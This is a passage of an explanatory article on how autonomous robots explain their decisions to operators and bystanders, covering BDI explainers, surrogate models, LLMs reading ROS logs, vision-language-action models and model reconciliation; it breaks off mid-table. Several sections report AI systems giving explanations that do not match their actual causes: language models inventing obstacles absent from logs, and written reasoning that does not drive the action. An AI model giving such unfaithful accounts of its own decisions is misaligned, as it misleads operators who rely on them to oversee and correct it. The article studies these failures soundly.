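# Explaining autonomous robots' decisions to in-field operators, remote operators and untrained users

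## Robot decisions, explanations and the people who ask for them

An autonomous robot is one whose software, rather than a person, chooses some or all of its actions. These robots inspect hazardous sites, deliver goods, clean floors and fetch things in homes. People work beside them, supervise them from control rooms, or come across them by chance. Sooner or later, a robot does something that one of these people did not expect, and that person wants to know why.

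An explanation is information about why a robot did something, will do it or cannot do it, in a form the listener can use. Computer scientists have wanted programs that could explain their decisions for almost as long as artificial intelligence has existed. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical diagnosis program, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), these traces improved people's trust and insight but were still unsatisfying, because they were based on a narrow idea of what people consider a good explanation. The problem is harder for robots because their decisions result in a machine moving around people.

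Three kinds of listener come up often. An in-field operator works with the robot, within sight or reach of it. A remote operator supervises or directs the robot from elsewhere, through cameras, maps and data links. An untrained user uses, helps or meets the robot without having learned how it works.

### From a sensor reading to a movement

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover in a store where steel drums hold low-level radioactive waste. The rover patrols a series of waypoints (positions on its map) and takes a radiation reading at each one to check that the drums are sound. It must keep a set distance from the drums and, if possible, avoid high-radiation areas. In the paper's version, an obstacle blocks the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, so the rover goes to Waypoint C instead. In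 the slightly changed version used here, the rover still heads for B, but it turns away at the entrance to the direct aisle and takes a long route around the outer wall.

The robot makes that turn after several steps. The radiation detector produces raw values, which software converts into a statement the robot's program can reason with, such as "the direct aisle is a high-radiation area". Engineers call this statement a belief, meaning only that the program treats it as true. The program then uses its beliefs, its goal (a reading at every waypoint) and its rules to pick a plan, in this case to reach B by the outer wall. Finally, other software turns the plan into wheel commands. Luckcuck and colleagues use a BDI agent, a program that works from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, to choose the plan.

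A person may be puzzled by any of these steps. The detector may be faulty. The rover may form a wrong belief from a correct reading, for instance if the radiation came from a drum that someone was wheeling past. It may have a correct belief but choose an odd plan when a shorter safe route exists. Or the rover may be working properly, but the person watching cannot tell whether it is turning around on purpose or is lost. "Why did it do that?" can be a question about any of these, so a good explanation of what the wheels did will not help someone who doubts the detector.

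Beliefs are probably the hardest step to guess from outside. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that people cannot easily judge what a robot does and does not know about the physical surroundings they share with it. The rover, for example, detects radiation, which nobody in the aisle can see, and may well miss things that are plain to everyone else. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, write that people seldom need to ask each other "what are you doing?" because they share a type of body, background knowledge and context. They share none of these with a robot, so even a visible action may need a description.

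Some newer robots don't go through such clear steps. They run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that map camera images and a spoken or written instruction to movements. A robot like that may not store any statement about the aisle that an engineer could look up. Engineers can attach a language model to answer questions, but Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that it may make up its answers if it has no access to records of what the robot did and how it decided.

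### Three questions about one detour

A worker might be standing in the direct aisle. She sees a clear floor, and the rover came this way yesterday, so she might ask, "Why didn't it come down here today, and is there something in this aisle I should worry about?" If the reading is correct, the answer is more about her own safety than about the robot.

The remote operator sees on a map that the robot is leaving its planned route and will arrive later than expected. He asks, "Why did it take the outer route instead of the direct one, and do I need to step in?" He is deciding whether to make an intervention, which is an action that corrects, redirects or stops the robot.

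A visitor on a tour of the store sees a robot drive up to an opening, turn around and leave. She knows nothing about waypoints or routes, and asks what it is doing and whether it is lost.

The operator has asked a contrastive question, one of the form "why this and not that?". Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people's why-questions have this form even when they leave out the second half. What happened is the "fact", and the alternative the person had in mind is the "foil". People mostly ask about what they find abnormal or unexpected, so the foil is usually what they expected.

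Whether an answer is good depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. In Miller's example, "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the alternative was leaving the door closed, but not if it was turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, "Because the aisle has high radiation" answers an operator who expected the rover to take the direct route, but not one who expected it to stop and call him, because high radiation is just as good a reason for stopping.

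A known foil also makes explaining easier. To explain why the rover took the outer route *rather than* the direct one, the robot only has to cite the one reading and one rule that separate the two, whereas a complete account of the trip would have to cover the mission, the map, the motors and the battery. But people often leave the foil out, and then the robot has to ask for it or infer it.

Miller also reports a finer division by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that fits the store rather well. The operator compares two routes one rover could have taken. The worker compares the same rover at two times, yesterday and today. Someone who had just watched a second rover drive straight down the aisle would compare the two robots. Each comparison needs different information. Today's reading is enough for the operator, but the worker also needs to hear what has changed since yesterday.

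Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some why-questions have no foil and are plain requests for facts, which people make out of curiosity. The visitor seems to support their view, since she had no route in mind that the rover failed to take. Research on household robots also supports it. Wachowiak and colleagues asked 100 people what they would want to ask such robots and collected 1,893 questions. The largest category, about a fifth of the questions, concerned details of how the robot carried out its task. A system that can only answer "why this and not that?" would be unable to answer many of those people.

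### Place, knowledge and authority

The three group names mix location ("in-field" and "remote") with knowledge ("untrained"), so an electrician on her first day in the store is both an in-field operator and an untrained user. Remote operators can also differ in skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), novices, intermediate users and experts all supervised the same kind of simulated remote robot. It helps to distinguish where listeners are, what they know, and what they are able and allowed to do.

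A person's location determines what evidence she already has and how much danger she is in. The worker can see the aisle floor and hear the rover's motors, but she has no map. The operator has the map and perhaps the radiation readings, but he sees only what the cameras show of the aisle. He may need to be told that the floor is clear, but the worker doesn't because she can see it herself.

The labels "novice" and "expert" are often too simple to describe what a person knows. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) divides knowledge into formal knowledge (theory from study), instrumental knowledge (skill with tools) and personal knowledge (what people pick up by living and working somewhere). It separately classifies knowledge by whether it concerns the machine learning, the subject matter or the wider setting. A worker with ten years in the store and no robot training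 has a great deal of personal knowledge about drums and aisles, but very little knowledge of any kind about planning software. It would be misleading to call her a novice, because she may be the only person who knows that a leaking drum went into that aisle this morning.

A person's knowledge of robots mainly affects the wording and level of detail of an explanation. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han and Norton, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm that fails to pick up an object. An expert operator would hear "No valid inverse kinematics solution was found", which means that the software found no joint angles that would put the hand where it had to go. A bystander would hear "I could not reach the object." Both messages report the same failure, but only the first helps a specialist start diagnosing it.

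The third difference is what each person can do. The operator can send the rover a new route, the worker may have a stop button within reach but no way to steer, and the visitor can step back. Being able to act is also different from being allowed to. A visitor may be able to press the stop button without having permission, and an operator with full permission can do nothing while the data link is down. Luckcuck and colleagues add a nuclear inspector, who wants to know whether the rover would break a safety rule but does not want to drive it. The inspector asks "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum, and so needs an explanation of something that has not happened.

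Confusing these differences leads to bad designs. Suresh and colleagues object that role labels conflate what people know with what they need. For example, grouping doctors and patients as "consumers" of a medical model obscures their need for different explanations of the same output. Their work covers machine-learning systems in general, whose listeners may well be looking at the same screen. Role labels leave out more when the system is a robot, because where the listener is matters more.

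People with institutional authority also tend to get more detailed explanations. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) raises this problem using the example of a clinician who receives an alert about a high-risk patient. It lists the clinician's context, expertise and goal separately, then warns that designing around the clinician can shut out the patient, whom the decision affects most. The same could easily happen in the store if the operator who can redirect the rover gets a full radiation map while the worker standing in the radiation gets a flashing light.

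### What an explanation changes in the listener

Researchers still disagree about what counts as an explanation. In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared several competing definitions and found none that applies universally. The strictest requires the information to make any representative of the target group understand the matter, so a sentence that leaves a visitor confused does not count as an explanation. Leue and colleagues adopt a weaker definition, under which the information must contribute to understanding for a given group, context and goal. This seems more practical for robots, because explaining often takes several exchanges.

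The National Academies use "explanation" more narrowly, to mean an account that generally comes after a decision and gives the rationale for it. They distinguish this from the live display, which shows what the system is doing now. The distinction is useful, but the inspector's question about Waypoint X shows why work on robots often also covers future and impossible actions.

An explanation can change the listener's mental model, which is what they believe about how the robot works and what it will do. If the operator believes that the rover always takes the shortest route, the detour looks like a fault. Once he learns that the rover weighs distance against radiation, the next detour will not surprise him.

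Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. The standard definition, which the National Academies take from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) matches an explanation to each level: the current state of the world, the system's current decision, and information that lets the user predict its behaviour. For the rover's operator, level one is that the detector gave a high reading at the direct aisle, level two is that the rover is going around the aisle on purpose, and level three is that it will reach B late and will probably avoid the aisle on the way back too. An operator who hears only the reason for the turn may reach level two and still send someone to meet the rover at the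 wrong time.

A person's mental model changes more slowly than their situation awareness, which changes by the minute, and each affects the other. In the National Academies committee's opinion, people under time pressure will decide mostly from the live display, and explanations will mainly improve the mental model they use next time. This is expert judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the store example, where the operator has little time for reasons while the rover is turning but may have plenty an hour later.

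The last term is trust calibration, which means relying on the robot when it is right and not when it is wrong, rather than simply trusting it more. If the detector is broken and the aisle is safe, the explanation "The detector gave a high reading" lets the operator check a second instrument and overrule the rover. "I am taking the safest route" reassures him whether or not the detector works. The National Academies draw on a model by Lee and See in which trust can come from feelings, from familiar patterns of speech and behaviour, or from understanding the reasoning. An explanation in fluent site jargon can therefore increase trust regardless of its content, and the committee cites studies in which people relied too much on a system after receiving meaningless explanations.

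### Transparency and explainability in IEEE 7001

In March 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 2022) published standard 7001-2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) set out the definitions from its draft. The draft defines transparency as "the transfer of information from an autonomous system or its designers ...". The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the extent to which the system's internal state and decision-making are "accessible to non-expert stakeholders". The standard sets separate requirements for different groups of people.

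A time-stamped log of the rover's readings, beliefs and plans could thus make the detour transparent to a robot engineer but provide no explainability for the visitor. The drafters debated whether a log is enough. Some information is meaningless without context, but that context is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error.

The draft standard defines explainability more narrowly than most research does, reserving the term for non-experts. Under the standard, a technical answer to an expert remote operator is a matter of transparency, whereas Leue and colleagues, for example, would count it as an explanation.

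Winfield and colleagues point out that a naive user may need explanations of behaviour that a repair engineer finds obvious, even though the user does not need the engineer's understanding of the robot. For example, the fact that the rover avoids radiation, which the operator already knows, may be most of the answer a visitor needs.

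## How a robot's reasons are recorded and put into words

When a rover takes the outer route because of a radiation reading and the operator later asks why, the software can report that reading only if some component saved it. What a robot can truthfully explain therefore depends a good deal on what its engineers chose to record.

### Storing the reason with the decision

Luckcuck and colleagues propose designing record-keeping into the robot from the start. In their October 2022 architecture, all of the robot's information passes through one part of the software, the central executive. It consists of a BDI agent, which decides what the robot does, and an explainer, which keeps the records and answers questions. Other parts of the robot may exchange data directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the central executive receives the same data at the same time.

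For the rover's detour, the process would run like this:

1. The detector sends its raw reading, and the explainer stores it.
2. Software turns the reading into the belief "the direct aisle is a high-radiation area". The explainer stores the belief beside the reading.
3. The agent compares its beliefs with a set of plans that engineers wrote in advance for this mission. The new belief triggers a different plan, which is to reach Waypoint B by the outer wall. The explainer stores which belief triggered which plan.
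4. The agent sends the new route to the software that drives the wheels.

When the operator asks "why did you take the outer route?", the explainer follows this trace backwards, from the route to the plan, the belief and the reading. It could answer that the detector gave a high reading in the direct aisle and that the rover has to avoid areas with high readings when it can.

The record is valuable because it links each plan to the belief behind it. An ordinary log might show a high reading at 10:42 and a new route at 10:43, but the reader would have to guess that the reading caused the change, when a pallet could also have been blocking the aisle. The BDI agent's record shows which belief the program used to select the plan. An answer based on that record is a faithful explanation, meaning one that states the causes that actually produced the decision.

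The trace is less informative about where beliefs come from. Luckcuck and colleagues allow neural networks for narrow jobs such as recognising objects in camera images, but the network gives the agent no reasons for its output. If the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the explainer can report that the rover believed there was an obstacle, but not why. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle alongside the explanation, so that he can check the belief.

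Engineers can also check a BDI agent's decisions before they send the robot out. For agents written in the GWENDOLEN language, a tool can explore every way the program might run and prove, for instance, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. Because this property concerns only what the agent believes, a rover with a faulty map could satisfy it while parked in the wrong aisle.

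### Questions about things the robot did not do

The trace doesn't contain an answer to the nuclear inspector's question, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?", because the rover never tried to go there. Luckcuck and colleagues handle this with a dry run, in which the explainer gives the agent the instruction "go to Waypoint X" and triggers its reasoning as if the instruction were real. The agent searches for a plan, finds that the rule about distance from the drums forbids going there, and returns that result. The explainer can then answer that, according to the rover's map, Waypoint X is closer to a drum than the rover may go.

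Most agents would need some modification before they could do this, because the explainer has to identify which plan matches the question and the agent has to run its reasoning on demand. An inspector could then check the safety rules one at a time in simulation, before anyone connects the software to a robot. But a dry run relies on the agent's current beliefs, so if the map shows a drum in the wrong place, the rover may pass the dry run and then drive too close to the real drum.

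Whether the trace can answer the operator's contrastive question depends on the alternative he has in mind. It can explain why the rover took the outer route instead of the direct one, because the rover was following the direct route and dropped it. But if he expected the rover to stop and call him, and the agent never considered that, the trace has no entry about it. A dry run could probably supply the missing explanation if it used the beliefs the rover held when it turned rather than its current ones.

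*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) describes this difficulty using Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The bottom level covers questions that a system can answer from regularities in its data, such as how likely a collision is at this speed. The middle level covers questions about actions and their effects, including what the robot is going to do, how and why. A plan that lists each action with the conditions that trigger it is usually enough to answer these. "Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs at the top level, because the system has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Marfil and colleagues list nine ways in which research robots represent their knowledge for explanations, and place only three of them at the top level. Miller found that people's why-questions are mostly contrastive,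 so many of these robots cannot answer a very common kind of question.

Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture that they had not implemented when they wrote the paper, and they report no test of its explanations on operators or inspectors. They also point out that some earlier systems answered "why?" and "why not?" from an agent's records through debugging features, so those answers may suit software developers better than anyone else.

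### Explaining software from the outside

Many robots in service have no BDI agent from which to draw an explanation. Their software may be a commercial product that changes with every new customer, or a mixture of methods that even its engineers find hard to follow.

One alternative is to ask someone who knows the robot well. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes MIRIAM, a chat interface for operators of remote vehicles such as underwater robots. An expert watched videos of missions on the operators' usual display and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, whose branching conditions lead to the possible reasons for each behaviour. When an operator types a why-question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history and gives every reason that fits, with a confidence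 level of high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low (below 40).

In one sample conversation, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the operator asks again later, after more information has come in, MIRIAM gives only the GPS reason, now with high confidence.

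This method works with any kind of autonomy software, since nobody has to look inside it. The explanations should also make sense to operators, because the expert is one of them. But the tree contains the expert's beliefs about the vehicle, which may be wrong. If operators share a misconception, MIRIAM's explanations will confirm it. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues count the match between the explanations and the operators' mental models as an advantage. For training it probably is, but it also makes the method poor at revealing surprises. The researchers left formal tests with users for later work.

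A surrogate model, which uses data in place of the expert's commentary, is a simple model that engineers fit to a robot's recorded behaviour until it predicts what the robot will do. They then use it to explain the robot's more complicated decision-making. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, did this for two uncrewed boats that survey an area and avoid obstacles. They first interviewed an expert from the company that developed the boats' software about how it selects a behaviour, and sketched its decision-making as a tree. They used the sketch to choose five of the boats' internal states to record, including the current objective, the type of progress and whether the boat had found an obstacle.

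They collected 5,056 records from ten simulated missions, each pairing the five states with one of six behaviours, such as "transit", "survey" or "avoid obstacle". They compared several kinds of model on this data and chose a decision tree, which was about as accurate as a neural network and much easier to read. When the tree predicts a behaviour, the system works out which states contributed most to the prediction and turns the result into a sentence. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) describes an earlier version of the idea, in which the explanation software ran on shore, so that it needed only the data the vehicles sent back during the mission.

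The surrogate tree picked the right behaviour about 90 per cent of the time in simulation. In a trial with real boats on the Charles River in Boston, it reached 99 per cent on 1,331 records. The trial may have been easier because it left out the "hold position" behaviour, which the tree sometimes confused with others in simulation.

These figures measure whether the surrogate predicts the rover's behaviour correctly, but not whether it relies on the same factors as the rover. Suppose the high-radiation aisles in the waste store are also the narrow ones. A surrogate trained on aisle width would predict the rover's detours perfectly, and its explanation to the operator would be that the rover avoids narrow aisles. He would discover the error only when the rover entered a narrow, clean aisle or avoided a wide, contaminated one.

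Gavriilidis and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. In one simulated mission, the system gave a false explanation because the progress state had not yet been updated to show that the survey had begun. All the errors in the river trial were also confusions between travelling and surveying. The researchers suspect that the vehicle's software has a further internal state that they did not log. A missing state is hard to notice from outside, and these errors occurred when the vehicle switched between two behaviours, which is when an operator is likely to ask what is going on.

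In the case of the false explanation, the decision tree had used three of the logged states to reach its prediction. The researchers also calculated Shapley values, a standard estimate of how far each input moves a model's prediction away from its expected value, and these attributed the prediction to the current objective alone. Even with a simple surrogate, then, two reasonable methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, and neither directly explains the boat's own decision.

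### Language models that read the logs

Most robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. Many of these programs also write short status lines in English to a shared log, mainly for programmers. Scheltinga's *Personalising Explanations for Robot Failures in Robot Operating System using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* describes several attempts to turn these status lines into explanations.

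An early system by Fernandez-Becerra and colleagues used fixed rules to answer two questions, including "Why has the robot changed the path?" If the robot's distance from its goal had increased by more than a set amount and an obstacle was nearby, the program printed "I have changed the planned path because there was an obstacle". That explanation will often be true, but the rule only checks that the two things happened together. The programmer assumed that one caused the other. If the rover turned away from radiation while a pallet stood near the entrance, the program would wrongly give the pallet as the reason.

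Language models let people ask whatever they like. A complete log is often too long to give to the model, so a later system by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues, which Scheltinga also describes, uses retrieval. It stores the log entries in a database that can be searched by meaning. When a person asks a question, the system finds the entries that best match it and puts them into a prompt with the question and some instructions. The language model uses this prompt to write an answer.

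A language model writes text that is likely given its prompt, so a missing log entry can lead it to invent an answer. Suppose the prompt contains the rover's new route but not the radiation reading. Mobile robots usually change path because of obstacles, so the model can write "an obstacle blocked the aisle" without any record of an obstacle, and this answer will read as well as a true one.

Retrieval can fail even when the relevant entry exists. The question "Why did it turn around?" is not very similar to the entry "dose rate above limit, sector 4", so a similarity search may miss that entry. Scheltinga names search quality and the amount of text that fits into the prompt as the main limits of this approach.

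Answering the operator's question about the detour would require a log of the radiation reading with its time and place, the belief the software drew from it, the plan before and after it changed, and the condition that caused the change. Answering "why not stop and call me?" would also require a record of the options the robot rejected. Standard logs seldom contain all this. Scheltinga added custom messages to the robot's software to make its logs more detailed before trying to generate explanations.

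The model also has to account for how the robot's programs fit together, because a fault in one often shows up in the log of another. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) reports a test of nine language models on 1,230 questions about three systems built on ROS2, the current version of the framework. The models could answer questions about architecture accurately, though some did better than others. But they repeatedly made errors about how the parts of a system communicate.

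Scheltinga tried to improve the answers by training a small open model, Mistral 7B, on robot logs. The data came from 75 simulated runs in which a wheeled robot drove between waypoints. Some runs included unexpected obstacles or waypoints the robot could not reach. A larger model, GPT-4o, wrote answers to questions about these runs, and Scheltinga checked them by hand for errors and made-up details. GPT-4o then rewrote the trained model's answers at different lengths and for experts or non-experts.

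Seventeen people with robotics training compared original and rewritten answers to five questions, with the relevant log messages available. The rewritten answers were significantly clearer for three questions, and accuracy against the log did not differ significantly for any. The lack of obvious harm from rewriting is encouraging, but the test checked each answer only against the log, not against the robot itself. An answer can agree with every line of a log and still give the wrong cause if the log omits the right one.

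### Templates and generated text

Once a system has found a reason, it has to put it into words. One way is to fill in a template, which is a sentence with blanks, such as "The vehicle is transiting to [place]". MIRIAM uses templates. *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues, 2020) also uses them, and defines a set of failure types and matching explanations for robots whose software stores beliefs in a readable form.

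Engineers can read every template before the robot goes into service, and two operators who ask the same question at the same moment get the same answer. However, someone has to foresee each question and each type of failure. A visitor who asks whether the rover is lost gets nothing useful from a template about route changes.

Generated text can handle questions that nobody foresaw, and people seem able to use it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) reports a study in which online participants saw simulations of a robot failing at tasks in an office. One group got no explanations, another got explanations scripted by hand, and another got explanations from a trained model. Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failure and its solution. The researchers conclude that the generated explanations worked as well as the scripted ones, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group,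 the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends more on where its stated cause comes from than on whether a template or a language model produces the wording. Fernandez-Becerra's template could state a false cause even in a sentence that its author had carefully checked, and a language model could generate a sentence giving the true cause if the prompt contained it.

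The system developed by Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues uses an ontology, a formal catalogue of things and the relations between them, to determine what the explanation should contain. A language model then turns that content into natural sentences. This arrangement seems sensible for the rover, too. The explainer would supply the reading, the belief and the plan, and the language model would only phrase them. The model could still drop a "probably" or add a detail, so engineers would want to compare the final sentence with the record.

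### A guide dog that announces its movements

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving a language model more or less of a robot's navigation data. A four-legged robot with a rigid handle led 12 people along an indoor hallway with chairs and passing pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks.

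A camera and an object detector listed nearby objects with their distance and direction, and the navigation software supplied the planned route. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 turned this information into phrases of up to eight words, which a speaker on the robot played. Each person made two trips under each of three conditions and rated the explanations and their trust in the robot on five-point scales.

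| Data given to the language model | Time between updates | Example of a phrase | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 seconds | "Chairs detected left side, far away. Continue forward safely." | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and route | 3 seconds | "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward." | 3.74 |
| Obstacles over several camera frames, and route | 2 seconds | "Person left 4.7m. Continue forward, path clear ahead." | 3.26 |

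Participants were most satisfied when they heard about obstacles and the route every three seconds. They were significantly less satisfied with faster updates, which several sighted participants found excessive. The two blind or visually impaired participants did not complain of overload, and Young and colleagues suggest that these two needed frequent updates to stay oriented in an unfamiliar place.

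The effect of the route data alone is less certain. The fairest comparison is between the two conditions with three-second updates, where the gain from 3.30 to 3.74 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Trust was also highest with route data and slower updates, at 3.81 against 3.49 with faster updates, but that difference narrowly missed significance. The results suggest that route data help, but a dozen people are too few to be sure.

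The robot's instructions also contained errors. With the route data, the robot sometimes announced a turn that did not exist. With obstacle data alone, the example in the table still includes the instruction to "continue forward safely", although the model had no route to base this on. The object detector could not recognise walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. A phrase like "clear path ahead" could therefore mean only that the detector had found no object it could recognise.

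Both blind or visually impaired participants said that the robot's definite tone made them trust it more, and one said "it wasn't guessing". Chiyah Garcia and colleagues received similar informal feedback from MIRIAM's users, who indicated that words such as "probable" might lower their confidence in the system. This is a problem for designers because people may prefer a confident phrase to an honest one, and a person who cannot see the hallway has little chance of noticing the difference. Trust and satisfaction ratings were very strongly correlated in the guide dog study (0.95), but neither rating measures whether the robot's phrases were true.

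### Robots with no explicit plan

The guide dog's software could pass on a planned route, but a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, may have no explicit plan. Developers have so far addressed this in some models by training them to write out a plan or their reasoning before they act. The text resembles the explainer's trace in the BDI design, but showing it to the operator as the robot's reasons could mislead.

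Sometimes a robot's written plan does not match its movement. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to put soup and butter in a basket. The plan correctly states that the next step is to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese. In the paper's tests on familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from movements that did not carry them out.

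Their remedy is to generate several possible movements, simulate the result of each, and have another model choose the one that best fits the written plan. This raised success by 8 per cent on familiar tasks, and by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods on new combinations of skills. It also helps anyone standing near the robot use the text to predict what it will do next, though the text may still not give the reason for the movement.

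*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a self-driving car's driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the car's action. Written reasoning can improve the driving without being faithful.

The structure of the models explains how. If *o* is what the cameras see, *z* is the written reasoning and *a* is the action, a typical model chooses its action with probability π(*a* | *z*, *o*), which depends on both the reasoning and the images. The images offer a way around the text. The model can work out the action from *o* directly and produce *z* alongside it, as a story that happens to fit. Foutter and colleagues define the faithful case as a chain:

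*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*

Here *z*₁ describes the scene, *z*₂ justifies a move and *z*₃ names the manoeuvre, and each step depends only on the one before it. This suggests testing whether the reasoning is faithful by replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text. If the car does not then turn right, the text was not controlling it.

Such tests are impractical to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues use a weaker check. They trained a critic model to assess whether the scene description fits the images, whether each step follows from the last, and whether the movement fits both the named manoeuvre and the justification. A faithful model would pass all of these checks, but an unfaithful one could also pass by producing a consistent explanation that played no part in choosing the movement.

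They also compared Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, before and after extra training that rewarded better driving. A person judged the written reasoning in 200 samples. The driving often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which is hard to explain if the reasoning determined the driving.

When Foutter and colleagues used the critic's scores as a reward in training, faithfulness by their measure rose by 4 per cent compared with a method that rewards only agreement between text and action, and by 18 per cent compared with training on driving error alone. They also edited images to create rare situations, reasoning that if a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, it should drive straight on once the tree is removed. Their model was 1.6 times as responsive to such changes as a leading model. This is better evidence than consistency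 between text and action, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. However, a car could respond to the missing tree through the images alone, so the result does not prove that the written reasons produced the action. For now, operators should treat such text as a fairly good forecast of the robot's behaviour but weak evidence of its causes.

### A car whose decisions pass through named concepts

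Another approach is to rebuild the neural network so that its decisions have to pass through something people can read. In September 2026, MIT News described a self-driving car that works this way in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The story reports on *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature*.

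Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), is a module in the middle of the neural network that plans the car's path. It translates the network's internal signals into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner has to use those concepts to choose what the car does. The display in the car shows the same concepts. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes, and also trained it to imitate the original planner's driving. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the paper's senior authors at Motional, puts the difference in driving ability at less than 1 per cent.

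This is a stronger basis for faithfulness than written reasoning, because the planner cannot bypass the concepts. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The planner was reacting to a vehicle that did not exist, which a person watching the road could hardly have guessed. But CW-Net did not explain why the planner detected a vehicle there. As with the rover's beliefs, the explanation goes back only as far as the concept.

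In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the safety driver assumed that it had planned to. The display indicated that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. Instead, an emergency braking system was stopping the car when it got too close. MIT News reports that the model was not properly set up to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car as a whole detected the cyclist but the planner did not use that information in its decisions. The driver learned to be more careful around cyclists, although nothing in the car's visible behaviour had suggested a problem.

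In larger online simulations based on real driving in Las Vegas, people who saw CW-Net's explanations were also significantly better at predicting what the car would do. But the cyclist test also shows a limit of the method, because the system that stopped the car was outside CW-Net. The driver could learn from the display that the planner was ignoring the cyclist, but only follow-up analysis confirmed that the backup system was braking. Luckcuck and colleagues avoid this problem by routing all of a robot's information through the central executive, since the explainer can't report what a component does on its own.

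## Fitting an explanation to what the listener already knows

A robot with a complete and faithful record of its reasons still has to choose which ones to give, since each listener already knows some of them. Researchers in automated planning, the study of programs that work out sequences of actions, treat this choice as a mathematical problem called model reconciliation. The robot explains its plan by telling the listener the facts missing from their understanding of its task.

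### When the robot's best plan looks wrong

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from two models of the same task. A model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with each action's cost, required conditions and effects. The robot plans with one model, *R*. The listener's beliefs about the robot's task form a different model, *L*.

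Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, which is infinite if the plan would not work, and let best(*M*) be the lowest cost of any plan in *M*. The robot's plan is the best one in its own model:

*C*(π, *R*) = best(*R*)

The listener, however, can think of a cheaper one:

*C*(π, *L*) > best(*L*)

An explanation *E* is a set of corrections to *L*, each of which agrees with *R*. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is also the best one in the corrected model:

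*C*(π, *L* + *E*) = best(*L* + *E*)

A minimal explanation is the smallest complete one. Every correction has to agree with *R*, so the robot cannot persuade the listener with a convenient falsehood, though *R* itself may be wrong.

Suppose the rover in the waste store has three routes to its next waypoint and picks the unblocked route with the lowest score. In this invented example, the corridor scores 10, a side passage 12 and the long way round 15. A pallet is blocking the corridor. The detector shows high radiation in the side passage, and a rule in the rover's software adds 8 to the score of a route with high radiation. This raises the side passage's score to 20, so the rover takes the long way.

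The worker and the operator both know the rule. The worker has seen the pallet but has no radiation reading, while the operator has the reading but no camera view of the corridor. The visitor knows only the basic costs of the three routes.

| Whose model | Corridor | Side passage | Long way | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | Blocked | 12 + 8 = 20 | 15 | Long way |
| Worker | Blocked | 12 | 15 | Side passage |
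| Operator | 10 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 15 | Corridor |
| Visitor | 10 | 12 | 15 | Corridor |

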